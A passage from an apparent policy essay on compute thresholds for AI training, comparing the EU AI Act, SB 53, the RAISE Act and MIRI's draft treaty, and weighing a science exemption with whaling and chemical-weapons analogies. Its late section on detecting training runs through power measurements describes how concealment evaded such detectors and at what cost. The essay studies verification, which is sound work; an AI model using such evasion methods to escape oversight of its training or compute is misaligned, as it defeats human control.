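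*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the AI Act in July 2026 but left the 10²⁵ threshold in place, as the consolidated text of *Article 51* on the AI Act Service Desk shows. The Commission must change the threshold when necessary to keep up with better algorithms or hardware.

### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

The two best-known American state laws set a compute threshold ten times the EU's. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act that December. Both laws set the threshold for a frontier model at 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (2026). They require developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but do not ban large runs.

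The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 excluded accredited colleges and universities when they did academic research. The governor and legislators later agreed on amendments that brought the law closer to California's. A university exclusion would not clearly cover a national laboratory. For example, a company set up by Stony Brook University and the research organisation Battelle runs Brookhaven, the DOE laboratory in New York State.

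California's SB 53 places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, a test better suited to companies than to publicly funded laboratories. It also set up a group to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster for AI research. States have limited power over federal activities, so it is doubtful that a state law such as SB 53 could bind a DOE laboratory. The question has not arisen in practice, because Apertus 70B, the largest public run, used about a sixteenth of the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold.

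### The MIRI draft agreement

In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, published a much more detailed draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The treaty would have the United States and China lead a coalition to prevent the development of superintelligence until it is safe, possibly for decades. The paper defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

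The main limits are:

| Limit | What it applies to | Consequence above the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | Any training run | Advance approval and monitoring |
| 10²³ FLOP | Post-training runs | Ban |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | Any training run | Ban |
| 16 H100-equivalents | A cluster of chips | Declared site with inspections |

Under the agreement, each member state would promise not to carry out a banned run or let anyone in its jurisdiction do so, so the ban would cover governments and their national laboratories as well as companies.

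Scher and colleagues count operations more strictly than Miotti does. They use the total number of operations, regardless of format, or the 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so a developer could not halve the count by switching to 8-bit numbers. Operations used to train a scientific model in 32-bit arithmetic would probably count double.

The requirements for the monitored range would be demanding for a university group. If the Finnish team had trained Poro 34B under this agreement, Finland would have had to report the run to a Coalition Technical Body beforehand and provide all the training code and data. Inspectors from both the United States and China would then have had to visit the LUMI data centre and approve the run in writing. The technical body could also have requested copies of the model during training and ordered a pause if the model's abilities looked worrying.

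Monitored runs could use only techniques on an approved list. For Apertus, the Swiss team changed both the optimiser and a mathematical function inside the model. The team would have needed approval for each change not on the list.

### Room for science in the MIRI draft

The draft by Scher and colleagues does not exempt science as a whole, but it lets the technical body grant carve-outs for medical technology, self-driving cars, AI safety tests and anything else the body's head considers safe. A carve-out can allow a run above 10²⁴ FLOP under supervision, or create a presumption that runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP will get approval. The United States and China could each veto any carve-out.

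Scientists might need a research exemption to train weather models. The developers of AERIS, one such model, sustained 10.21 exaflops on Aurora. At that rate, a training run would reach the draft treaty's threshold for monitoring in 16 minutes and its threshold for a ban in 27 hours. The draft's definition of a training run covers any process that adjusts an AI's parameters, so a model that can only forecast the weather is not automatically exempt.

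The research rules are more generous. Scher and colleagues permit and encourage work on particular applications, such as climate modelling, materials science and drug discovery, as long as it does not advance general abilities. They restrict research on training methods that would make general-purpose models much stronger or much cheaper to train, and on methods for spreading training over many places where that would enable the development of superintelligence outside monitored sites. Research like the experiment that trained one small model across Snellius, LUMI and Frontier would therefore need a ruling on whether it is allowed, although all three machines would be under inspection.

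### What an inspected supercomputer would look like

The draft gives "every supercomputer" as an example of a covered cluster. According to the draft, no clear line separates AI chips from other advanced chips, so the limit is based on total computing speed. Eleven LUMI nodes exceed the limit of 16 H100-equivalents, as do five nodes of Alps or JUPITER. LUMI as a whole has almost 290 times the limit and would be covered even if it were used only for climate simulation.

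The country hosting such a machine would have 120 days to declare its location, chips, serial numbers and network links. It would have to update the register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving a chip. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors certified their destruction.

Inspection would then be continuous. Possible methods include resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, declarations of what each job does, and rerunning some jobs to check the declarations. If inspectors could not tell what the chips were doing, the operators would have to switch the chips off.

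The technical body could also restrict the hardware. Slowing the links between chips would make large-scale training impractical, but it would also hinder the many simulations that need fast links. Limiting number formats could work better. If inspectors could confine JUPITER's chips to 64-bit arithmetic, conventional simulations would run normally, while training would be about 15 times slower. Training is mostly matrix multiplication, and the H100's matrix circuits perform about 67 trillion 64-bit operations a second, compared with 989 trillion 16-bit operations. The limit would also prevent scientists from using shorter numbers to emulate 64-bit arithmetic, as some expect them to do on newer chips. No reliable remote lock of this kind exists yet. Scher and colleagues think secure controls built into chips need another two to five years of development.

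Sites sensitive for national security could get more automated checks and fewer visits by foreign inspectors. Los Alamos, which has OpenAI's reasoning model on a classified network, would be an obvious candidate. The paper concedes that different rules for different sites might make the agreement look unfair.

### Why MIRI chose these numbers

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training. Developers can, however, estimate compute in advance, and inspectors can check it.

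MIRI set the 10²⁴ FLOP ban in its example agreement slightly below the training compute of the strongest open models of August 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* estimates that a run at the limit would cost around a million dollars. MIRI says nobody knows how much compute a superintelligence would take, and compares the situation to driving in fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance. It also expected at least a year or two to pass before any agreement took effect, and better algorithms to make each FLOP more productive in the meantime.

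The post-training limit deals with models that already exist. By mid-2025, developers had trained 50 to 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP and had published the parameters of many of them. A treaty cannot recall published parameters, so the draft lets people use those models but not modify them heavily.

The 10²² threshold and the chip limit go together. Scher and colleagues assume that 16 H100s work in 8-bit arithmetic at half their peak speed:

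- Reaching 10²² FLOP takes about a week.
- Reaching 10²⁴ FLOP takes about two years.

Someone with a small, undeclared cluster could therefore break the reporting rule but would find it hard to reach the banned level of compute. On 16 H100s, with 16-bit arithmetic and 40% utilisation, a run would take 18 days to reach the reporting threshold and five years to reach the banned level. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, more than nearly all hobbyists could afford. But MIRI's *Summary*, from May 2026, notes that a well-funded university laboratory has a cluster of about that size. University groups with slightly more chips would have to move them to an inspected site or use someone else's remotely.

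The May summary keeps all the thresholds from the original draft. Scher and colleagues republished the proposal in conference proceedings in July 2026. They acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will to adopt it.

### The public runs against the limits

The table below applies the draft to the main public runs as if it had been in force when they began. The last column compares each run's compute with the threshold for a ban, which is 10²⁴ FLOP for new models and 10²³ FLOP for further training of older ones.

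| Run | Training compute, FLOP | Treatment | Share of the banned amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trillion-parameter test on Frontier | 1.2 × 10²¹ | Free | 0.1% |
| Mula-220B-A10B, stopped early | 6.0 × 10²¹ | Free | 0.6% |
| FinGPT 13B | 2.4 × 10²² | Monitored | 2% |
| FORGE, largest model | 3.5 × 10²² | Monitored | 4% |
| AuroraGPT-7B | 8.4 × 10²² | Monitored | 8% |
| Poro 34B | 2.1 × 10²³ | Monitored | 21% |
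| BLOOM | 3.9 × 10²³ | Monitored | 39% |
| Viking 33B | 4.0 × 10²³ | Monitored | 40% |
| EuroLLM-22B | 5.3 × 10²³ | Monitored | 53% |
| Apertus 8B | 7.2 × 10²³ | Monitored | 72% |
| Apertus 70B | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | Banned | 630% |
| Poro 2 70B, from Llama 3.1 | 7.0 × 10²² | Monitored | 70% |
| Apertus 1.5 8B, from Apertus 8B | 1.9 × 10²³ | Banned | 190% |
| Apertus 1.5 70B, from Apertus 70B | 8.4 × 10²³ | Banned | 840% |

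The Swiss team described most of the training for Apertus 1.5 as continued pretraining. The larger model took 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP, which is below the threshold for the general ban. But the draft classifies all further training of a model created before the agreement as post-training. If the first Apertus predated the agreement and version 1.5 did not, the lower post-training limit of 10²³ FLOP would apply, and the team could have trained the 70-billion-parameter model on only about 240 billion more tokens. The Finnish group used 165 billion tokens for Poro 2 70B, which keeps it within that limit.

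The rule therefore most restricts groups that want to keep updating their own large model. It would often still allow teaching an existing model another language. Article II sets the limits per run and does not specify whether several smaller runs on the same model are counted together, so a developer might try to split one large update into parts.

The definition of a training run also includes large searches for good settings if they update a model's parameters. It could therefore cover some of the trial work that often takes more computing than the final run. Counting this work might raise BLOOM's total considerably, but the total would have to more than double to reach the banned level.

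Most public projects would thus have been legal with permission. The one whose compute came closest to that of company models would have been illegal even with permission. So would Arcee's Trinity Large, at 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and so would Genesis-Science-1 if it uses the same share of its parameters per token as Trinity Large and at least as much text.

### How quickly the machines could reach the limits

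The completed runs used small parts of their machines or lasted only a few months. To find how long a whole machine would need, divide the limit by its useful speed. For JUPITER at 40% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, that speed is:

**24,000 chips × 989 trillion × 0.40 ≈ 9.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP a second**

The figures for LUMI and Alps also use the chips' peak speeds. Aurora's figure is calculated from the 23 exaflops that its chips reached in matrix multiplication. Solstice is planned to have 100,000 NVIDIA Blackwell chips. DOE has not published which version, but the main ones perform roughly 2,250 to 2,500 trillion 16-bit operations a second.

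| Machine | Useful speed, exaflops | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁵ | Time to 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LUMI | 1.8 | 6.3 days | 63 days | 21 months |
| Alps | 4.3 | 2.7 days | 27 days | 9 months |
| Aurora | 9.2 | 1.3 days | 13 days | 4 months |
| JUPITER | 9.5 | 1.2 days | 12 days | 4 months |
| Solstice, as planned | 90–100 | 3 hours | 28–31 hours | 12–13 days |

Real runs would take longer than the table shows. The Swiss team reached 31% on 4,096 chips, and about 20% when it counted failures and downtime. At 20%, the times in the table would all double, and JUPITER would need eight months to reach 10²⁶.

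Committees that award supercomputer time for science already routinely allocate enough compute for a single training run that the MIRI draft would ban. The smallest usual INCITE award, 500,000 node-hours, would provide about 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP on Aurora at 40% utilisation. An award of 2 million node-hours would provide 6.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, almost exactly the compute used to train Apertus 70B.

### Algorithmic progress and fixed limits

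MIRI cites an estimate that better methods cut the compute needed for a given level of ability to a third each year, and says newer data point to a much faster decline. Even at the slower rate, a fixed compute limit soon loses much of its effect. A developer could match Apertus 70B, which took 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 2025, with less than 10²⁴ FLOP after about 20 months.

Two years of such progress would also help small clusters. A model that once needed 10²⁴ FLOP would need about 1.1 × 10²³, and sixteen H100s could train it in 81 days on MIRI's assumptions. A cluster of that size would not come under the rules for covered clusters, so inspectors would have no declared site to visit, although the run would still be illegal without approval.

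All the treaty proposals provide for lowering the limits later. Hausenloy and colleagues wanted to reduce theirs over time, and Miotti planned a review at least once a year. In the MIRI draft, the head of the technical body can change the thresholds immediately in an emergency, but after thirty days the United States and China must approve the change. Scher and colleagues also restrict research on better algorithms, because they doubt that lowering the limits would be enough. If algorithms kept improving, they write, ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. They are unsure whether anyone could monitor those computers, and they also consider such monitoring morally undesirable.

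Each reduction in the compute limit would subject more science to controls. At 10²³ FLOP, the ban would cover BLOOM, Poro 34B and the 8-billion-parameter Apertus, none of which was near the frontier of AI when it was released.

Anthropic provided new evidence of the problem on 4 December 2026. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, its chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), wrote that most Claude models released that year had taken less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. According to 机器之心, Kaplan thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without any run above that level. His colleague Sam McCandlish said that many runs had used considerably less. In *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) notes that the figures include post-training and calls them bad news for agreements that rely on verifying compute.

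Vladimir Nesov replied there that "most" leaves room for the strongest models to have used more than 10²⁶, and Anthropic has not published figures for each model that would rule this out. Still, the statement shows that a threshold at that level misses some very capable models.

Since June 2026, Anthropic has asked for regulation of large developers to start at 10²⁵ instead. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that McCandlish wants rules to depend on a model's abilities and the speed of AI-assisted research as well as compute. He also thinks the lower threshold would affect Anthropic more than most rivals, because he believes the company trains more efficiently.

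OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits based on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Better algorithms lower the loss, so it reflects progress that a count of operations misses. Kaplan objects that the measure leaves out everything a model gains from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its reasoning model o3 but scored worse on Anthropic's combined index of abilities, so a loss limit could stop the weaker model and allow the stronger one. Developers could also deliberately make their loss look worse at almost no commercial cost.

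### What the hardware does not supply

JUPITER could reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about four months, but to build a Claude model in that time, Jülich would also need good data, a tested training method and people who know how to combine them. Apertus 70B scored well below Meta's Llama of the same size despite almost equal pretraining compute, and the AuroraGPT team had one of the world's largest machines but struggled with unreliable software and hardware.

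The final training run also uses only a small part of a leading company's compute. Kaplan stresses that compute remains perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning need so much of it. MIRI estimates that 10²⁴ FLOP costs about $1 million, so a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would cost around $100 million. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure between July and September 2026, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Much of that presumably went to serving customers, but the rest could still pay for far more experiments than a public project can afford.

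Sharing a machine also limits the time available for a single run. EuroHPC JU controls at most half of the hours on its systems, and a four-month run on all of JUPITER would stop every other project there. Neither EuroHPC JU's rules nor INCITE's usual awards provide for such a run. Solstice would ease this limit more than any existing machine, because it could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in less than two weeks.

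Some of the missing inputs are becoming easier to obtain. Arcee is contributing a tested training recipe to Genesis-Science-1, DOE's laboratories can write training tasks, and open models can produce synthetic text. A laboratory with all of these would still need months of trial runs, which would be visible in its use of the supercomputer well before the final run began.

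## Whether an exemption for science can hold

A government that accepts a cap on training compute will want to keep using its scientific supercomputers, and its treaty partners will want to know what those machines are used for. A science exemption has to satisfy both the government and its partners. Drafters could write one in several ways, and their choice would determine which existing public models would have been legal.

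### Five ways to write the exemption

An exemption could cover:

- **by owner:** every run on a computer that belongs to a government or public university
- **by machine:** every run on a listed scientific computer
- **by declared purpose:** every run whose developers say it serves research
- **by type of model:** models of one subject, such as weather or proteins, but not general language models
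- **by size:** small runs automatically, and larger ones if an international body approves them

The table applies each design to Apertus 70B, AuroraGPT-7B and Genesis-Science-1 (GS1), the model that Arcee AI is building for DOE. The last row uses the MIRI draft's thresholds, which require approval for runs above 10²² FLOP and ban those above 10²⁴.

| Exemption | Apertus 70B | AuroraGPT-7B | GS1 |
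|---|---|---|---|
| By owner | Exempt | Exempt | Probably not, since Arcee supplies the computing |
| By machine | Exempt | Exempt | Only on a listed machine |
| By declared purpose | Exempt, unless research must be the only purpose | Exempt | Exempt |
| By type of model | Not exempt | Not exempt | Not exempt |
| By size | Needs a special permit | Needs ordinary approval | Depends on its unpublished compute |

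An exemption based on who owns the computer would be simple to write, but it would not limit the size or subject of a training run. A government could train a model of any size at a weapons laboratory, while a biologist who rented commercial accelerators to train a protein model would have to obey the cap. GS1 would be subject to the cap in a rented data centre but exempt on a DOE computer. Solstice would be hard to classify because companies are paying for it and DOE will host it.

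Exempting a list of machines would make inspection easier, because everyone would know where the machines were. But if drafters listed JUPITER for its climate simulations, they would also exempt a 10²⁶ FLOP training run there, which would take about four months. Companies would have a reason to move their training to listed machines. Listing only machines locked to 64-bit arithmetic would prevent this, if a reliable lock existed, but it would also rule out training a weather model such as AERIS, which did most of its arithmetic in 16 bits.

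The developers of all three language models could claim a scientific purpose. The Department of Energy describes its Genesis models as "designed specifically to accelerate scientific discovery", and Coles and colleagues, the engineers behind the Apertus run, call language models "instruments for scientific discovery". The exemption in the EU's AI Act is stricter because it requires research to be the sole purpose. Apertus would fail that test because its developers have said they also want it to serve the public and reduce dependence on foreign companies. The same model might pass if its developers had stated a narrower purpose in their application.

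An exemption by type of model would exclude all three. That seems excessive for AuroraGPT-7B, which was trained with 8% of the compute that the MIRI draft bans and is weaker than models anyone can download. The same rule would exempt a weather model of any size. It would also exempt a model trained on virus genomes, which could be dangerous in its own way. Some models fit neither category, such as the smaller FORGE models, which write English but learned it from papers in a single field.

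Drafters could instead list only the research they want to restrict. The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, has a draft treaty article that does this. The article covers better or cheaper methods of making frontier models, decentralised training, approaches to AI beyond machine learning, and the design and manufacture of AI chips. An international agency would classify this research as either controlled, which it would monitor, or banned. Countries could not fund, host or teach banned research, so a national laboratory would have no special status. A protein model would need no exemption from this article, though any limit on compute would still apply to it.

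Size limits with case-by-case approval handle the three models most sensibly. AuroraGPT-7B would go ahead after a check, Apertus 70B would need a justification for its scale, and Arcee would have to disclose GS1's planned compute before starting. But this approach would delay harmless work, since a weather model like AERIS could reach the approval threshold in minutes. It would also allow more capable models every year as training methods improved, unless the limits were lowered. Its success would depend largely on who gives the approval and what they ask.

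### The case against an exemption

Under most of these designs, governments could restrict companies while exempting their own laboratories. DOE runs the American laboratories and commissioned GS1, so it could hardly judge impartially whether GS1 counts as science. Rival countries would trust each other's judgement even less. China has the fastest machine on the TOP500 list, and American officials would want evidence beyond China's word about what it was running.

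Requiring outside approval would solve much of this problem. The MIRI draft lets the United States and China each veto any special permission, so neither could exempt itself. But either could also block the other's harmless research, or delay it to gain something in an unrelated dispute.

A more difficult objection is that almost any general model can be presented as a scientific tool, because most are useful in research. When DOE's scientists tested commercial models in 2025, a general model from OpenAI helped a physicist derive an equation. Reviewers therefore can't reject a model's scientific purpose as false, but they can ask whether the research requires training a new model. Argonne's scientists, for example, can already use open models far larger than AuroraGPT-7B. By this standard, GS1 would qualify only if it were expected to do something that existing models could not, even after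 light tuning. A project that studies how models are trained would have a stronger claim, since it can't do that research with a finished model.

Company partners complicate the accounting. On Solstice, companies and DOE will share the computing power in proportions that neither has published. An exemption could apply to individual jobs instead of the whole machine. This is feasible because the centres already keep separate accounts for companies that pay for private use. Experience is harder to separate. Silo AI learned to train large models partly on LUMI, and AMD then bought the company. A treaty that counted a company's GPU-hours on a public machine could still miss much of what the company gained there.

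Further training of an existing model takes little compute. The Finnish group's continued pretraining of Llama 3.1 70B took about 7.0 × 10²² FLOP, while Meta's original pretraining took roughly:

**6 × 70.55 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP**

The Finnish run used about 1% as much. The smallest usual INCITE award on Aurora would cover more than 20 runs of that size. An exempt laboratory could take a strong open model and train it further for any purpose.

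Compute caps in general have this weakness, because a company could do the same. Even sixteen H100s at 40% utilisation would finish a run of that size in about four months. The MIRI draft therefore sets a lower cap on further training, which applies to both laboratories and companies. Exempting science from this cap would remove it at some of the sites with the most chips.

The last objection comes from people who fear that humans could lose control of advanced AI. A model that is dangerous in itself is dangerous whether a company or a university trained it. A cap on training runs low enough to be certainly safe will tempt governments to exceed it for projects they consider vital. If runs above the cap might be catastrophic, that risk remains even when the laboratory has good intentions.

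For other dangers, it matters who develops the model. A laboratory that keeps a model on a closed network gives criminals less opportunity to misuse it than a company that sells access to everyone. But most public projects publish their weights, and DOE says its open models are meant to help with "lowering barriers to advanced AI capabilities". If misuse is the main worry, publishing a powerful model could be worse than selling access to it. The argument about control is also persuasive only for models powerful enough to escape control, and there is no evidence that any public project has trained one.

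### The case for an exemption

A large run on a public machine is hard to keep secret. INCITE's panel reads a proposal before a project gets any time, and the computing centre then records the node-hours the project uses. Companies do not have to explain their runs to a panel of outside scientists. The main Apertus 70B run used about 6 million GPU-hours, too many to go unnoticed on a machine that other scientists are waiting to use.

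But these reviewers look for scientific merit and working software, and nobody asks them to judge whether a model could be dangerous. The centres also know less about what their users do than the records suggest. Coles and colleagues report that researchers on Alps bring their own software in containers, packages that hold a program and everything it needs to run. When members of the Apertus project sent out huge numbers of web requests, outside internet providers reported the problem. A treaty could easily add questions about a model's size and abilities to the application form, but checking the answers would take more work.

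Supporters of an exemption can also argue that national laboratories are known sites whose staff are used to security rules. Los Alamos, for instance, runs an OpenAI model on a classified network. Such rules help prevent theft, but they are less reassuring to other countries because they also keep out foreign inspectors. Civilian centres such as CSC and CSCS, which have many outside users, would probably find it easier to accept inspectors.

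Open projects make checking easier still. The Swiss team published its data, code and operation counts, so outsiders can calculate the size of the Apertus run. However, this evidence arrives with the finished model, too late to stop the training. GS1's developers have also promised less openness than the Swiss team.

Most public runs have been far below the frontier. Among the public models trained from scratch, only Apertus 70B exceeded the limit set by the MIRI draft's general ban. This supports leaving most public research alone, but a limit based on size would do that without an exemption for science. An exemption makes a difference only for runs above the limit, so it would matter more if governments lowered the limit to keep up with better methods. Past runs are also a poor guide to what laboratories will do with machines such as Solstice.

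The lost science would matter. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the agreement in their MIRI draft "forgoes beneficial AI capabilities". A weather model that needs permission from two rival governments may come years late, and the people who would have used its forecasts do not contribute to the danger. Ordinary simulation could also suffer, since the draft would have operators switch off chips whenever inspectors could not tell what the chips were doing.

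Scher and colleagues would reply that scientists could keep using existing models, and that even a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable. Whether this reply is convincing depends on how likely one thinks a catastrophe is, and on whether a run of a given size adds to the risk. Someone who fears a model of Apertus's size will reject the exemption whatever the harm to science, while those who think the danger begins at a hundred times that size will see little reason to stop Apertus.

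### Telling training from simulation

If inspectors could reliably recognise ordinary simulations, they could leave most scientific work alone under any of the five designs. Computing centres have long wanted to identify jobs, mainly to use their machines more efficiently. *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (Tang and Chen, 2022) invited researchers to recognise jobs from a cluster's records of processor use, memory and file access. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) reports that earlier classifiers reached 95% accuracy at distinguishing AI workloads across ten model designs.

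*Governing Through the Cloud* also suggests that a customer who rents many accelerators with fast links between them is probably training a large model. This simpler clue is useless on a public supercomputer, because every large simulation uses the same fast links.

A job's power draw is not much help either in telling AI training from physical simulation. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models for Reducing Uncertainty* (2025) reports measurements of AI training, some of them from Brookhaven National Laboratory. The highest average was 7.79 kilowatts per node, well below the rated maximum of 10.2, and physical simulations also tend to stay below the maximum.

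The pattern of power use over time reveals more. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of a single NVIDIA H200. They made 930 five-second recordings, sampling the current 10 million times a second. The recordings covered 17 language models, each during training and ordinary use, and 25 non-AI workloads, including an idle chip.

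Their classifier first determines whether a recording shows AI work, then whether that work is training. It relies mainly on how quickly the current fluctuates. Training stands out because the chip draws less power during the optimiser's update, when it waits for memory, than during the rest of the step. The classifier was right 97% of the time on models that were not in its training data.

A classifier with 97% accuracy can still produce mostly false alarms. If a centre runs 1,000 jobs, of which 10 are training runs, and the classifier is right about 97% of each kind, it would flag almost all of the training runs but also about 30 of the other 990 jobs. Inspectors would have to check roughly 40 jobs to find the 10 training runs. They could manage that if they were able to ask for the code, but the false alarms would be a serious problem if each one automatically stopped a job.

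*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a way to detect training with a single meter for a whole facility, since a probe on every chip would be expensive. In large training runs, all the chips calculate at the same time and then exchange results, so the total power rises and falls about once a second. The timing drifts because every step waits for the slowest chip. A test for one fixed rhythm detected 98% of runs with a steady rhythm but only 23% when the rhythm drifted moderately.

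Kimpson and colleagues therefore borrowed a method for following faint signals in sonar and in searches for gravitational waves:

1. Divide five minutes of readings into overlapping pieces of 16 seconds.
2. In each piece, measure how strongly every possible rhythm stands out.
3. Find the path through the pieces that follows the strongest rhythms with the fewest sudden jumps.
4. Raise an alarm if the path scores higher than almost all paths from a facility without a large training run.

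The method caught at least 96% of undisguised runs, with false alarms in 1% of five-minute periods. At that rate, a meter running all day would give about three false alarms (288 periods × 1%). The team reduced this to roughly one per thousand days by combining the evidence from many periods. The meter needs to take only two readings a second.

These results do not yet show that a meter could be used to police a public supercomputer. The power readings came from a mathematical model in which one job used nine tenths of the facility's AI power, whereas public machines usually run many jobs at once. The test also compared training with ordinary use of a finished model, not with scientific simulation. Kimpson and colleagues warn that other programs with a similar rhythm can set off the alarm. A simulation that repeats the same calculations at every time step could do this.

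Operators may also try to hide a run. The most successful method in the simulations escaped detection in 13% of day-long runs. In a small real training test, it nearly doubled the compute needed to reach the same result. In Gargiulo and Kulp's tests, concealment slowed training by 28% to 69%, and their classifier caught most attempts once they had trained it on similar ones. Both studies tried only a limited number of methods, so a determined government might find better ones.

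Records of number formats could also help by separating a traditional 64-bit climate code from 16-bit training, though less clearly if scientists begin to imitate 64-bit arithmetic with shorter numbers. Network traffic differs too, because copies of a language model combine their gradients at every training step, whereas a climate simulation mostly passes values between neighbouring regions of the atmosphere. But network taps and logs inside chips, as Kimpson and colleagues point out, require inspectors to trust hardware that the operator controls, while an outside power meter does not.

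Even with a perfect detector of training, inspectors would not know what a model was learning. AERIS and Apertus, for example, both went through forward passes, backward passes and optimiser updates. An exemption by type of model would therefore require someone to examine the code and data. Detection methods are more useful for an exemption by size, because they can reveal a run that nobody declared and support an operator's statement that a job is a simulation.

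### Whaling "for purposes of scientific research"

Countries have already tested an exemption based on declared purpose in international law. The 1946 whaling convention lets a government issue permits to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research". Member countries agreed in 1982 to stop commercial whaling. Japan accepted the ban in 1986 and the following season began an Antarctic research programme that killed more than 6,700 minke whales over 18 years. A larger programme, JARPA II, followed in 2005, and Australia took Japan to court over it in 2010.

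The court decided in the International Court of Justice's *Whaling in the Antarctic (Australia v. Japan)* (2014) that a country's own view of its programme could not settle the matter. It asked two questions:

1. Does the programme involve scientific research?
2. Are its design and its use of lethal methods reasonable in relation to its stated objectives?

The judges looked at how Japan had chosen the number of whales to catch, how many it actually caught, whether it had considered non-lethal methods, how long the programme would last, what it had published and whether it worked with other researchers. They did not define science or decide whether Japan's objectives were worthwhile.

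JARPA II failed on the second question. Japan had roughly doubled its yearly target for minke whales to about 850 and added 50 fin and 50 humpback whales, without adequately explaining the numbers. Over seven seasons it caught 18 fin whales and no humpbacks, yet left the targets unchanged. It had killed about 3,600 minke whales and could point to two peer-reviewed papers, neither of which concerned the programme's objectives. By twelve votes to four, the court found that the permits did not qualify as scientific and ordered Japan to revoke them.

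The second question would work well for training runs. An inspector could ask why a project needed 70 billion parameters or 15 trillion tokens, and whether an existing model would do. The Swiss team has a good record of publication and cooperation, but it would have to explain why it raised its target from 9 trillion tokens to 15 trillion during the run. The AuroraGPT team planned a model with a trillion parameters and reached 7 billion. A similar gap counted against Japan, but technical trouble explains most of Argonne's, so inspectors would have to consider the reasons for a gap as well as its size.

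The ruling also suggests how to treat company partners. The court accepted that Japan could sell the whale meat and use the money for research, as long as it killed no more whales than the research required. By analogy, a company could benefit from an exempt run, but the scientific aim alone would have to justify the run's size.

In *The ICJ Whaling Case*, Gogarty and Lawrence (2017) criticise the court's test as circular because it measures a programme against objectives the country chose itself. Japan still lost, so the test can catch a badly justified programme, but a better-written one might pass. GS1's aim of accelerating discovery across many sciences is so broad that almost any amount of compute could seem reasonable.

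Japan obeyed the order and then looked for other ways to continue whaling. It cancelled that year's Antarctic hunt, but the government soon announced plans for a new research programme there, according to the South China Morning Post's *Japan to start new 'research whaling' in Antarctic, despite IWC resolution*. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan records that in October 2015 the country stopped accepting the court's compulsory jurisdiction over disputes about research on marine life. The new programme targeted 333 whales a year, and the Institute of Cetacean Research says its main objectives were to prepare for future commercial whaling.

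In December 2018 Japan gave notice that it was leaving the convention. It resumed commercial whaling in its own waters on 1 July 2019, with a first-year limit of 383 whales (*Understanding Japan's Resumption of Commercial Whaling under International Law*, 2023). In its own account, *Agriculture, Fisheries and Forest*, the ministry blames the other members for rejecting Japan's proposals and ignoring the convention's aim of developing the whaling industry. Antarctic research whaling ended with the withdrawal.

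A country might also leave a compute treaty if it lost an important case. A ruling could also come too late. The whaling case lasted nearly four years, and Japan kept hunting while it was under way, but JUPITER could complete a 10²⁵ FLOP run in about 12 days at 40% utilisation. An inspector would therefore have to apply the court's questions before training began.

### Chemical weapons research in small amounts

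The Chemical Weapons Convention relies less on judging a country's purpose. Its Schedule 1 lists the most dangerous chemicals, including nerve agents such as sarin. Countries may use them only for research, medicine, pharmaceuticals and protection against chemical weapons. The limits are in the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*:

| Amount | Where | Oversight |
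|---|---|---|
| Under 100 grams a year | Any laboratory, but not for work on protection | No international declaration or inspection |
| 100 grams to 10 kilograms a year | Approved research, medical or pharmaceutical facilities | Declarations and inspections |
| Up to 10 kilograms a year | One additional approved facility for work on protection | Declarations and inspections |
| Up to 1 tonne in the whole country at any time | Includes the output of one main small-scale facility | Declarations, inspections and monitoring instruments |

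A country must announce a new declared facility at least 180 days before it opens and submit production plans before each year begins. At the smaller declared sites, inspectors check that amounts are "correctly declared and consistent with needs for the declared purpose". The main facility must also be physically unsuited to mass production, with no reaction vessel larger than 100 litres and no production lines that run continuously.

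The system works routinely, though countries sometimes submit their declarations late. *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026), from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), lists 24 countries that declared plans for Schedule 1 facilities in 2026, three of which missed the deadline. Of the 90 countries that declared relevant chemical activities of any kind for 2024, 21 were late.

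Several of these rules would carry over to computing. A treaty could leave small runs free, require declarations for larger ones and confine the largest to a few inspected sites. It could also set a national total, which the MIRI draft lacks. Suppose each country could use 10²⁴ FLOP a year to train research models. That would be enough to train AuroraGPT-7B almost twelve times or BLOOM twice, but Apertus 70B would take more than six years' allowance. Governments could pool their shares for a joint model, and scientists would have to decide which runs mattered most.

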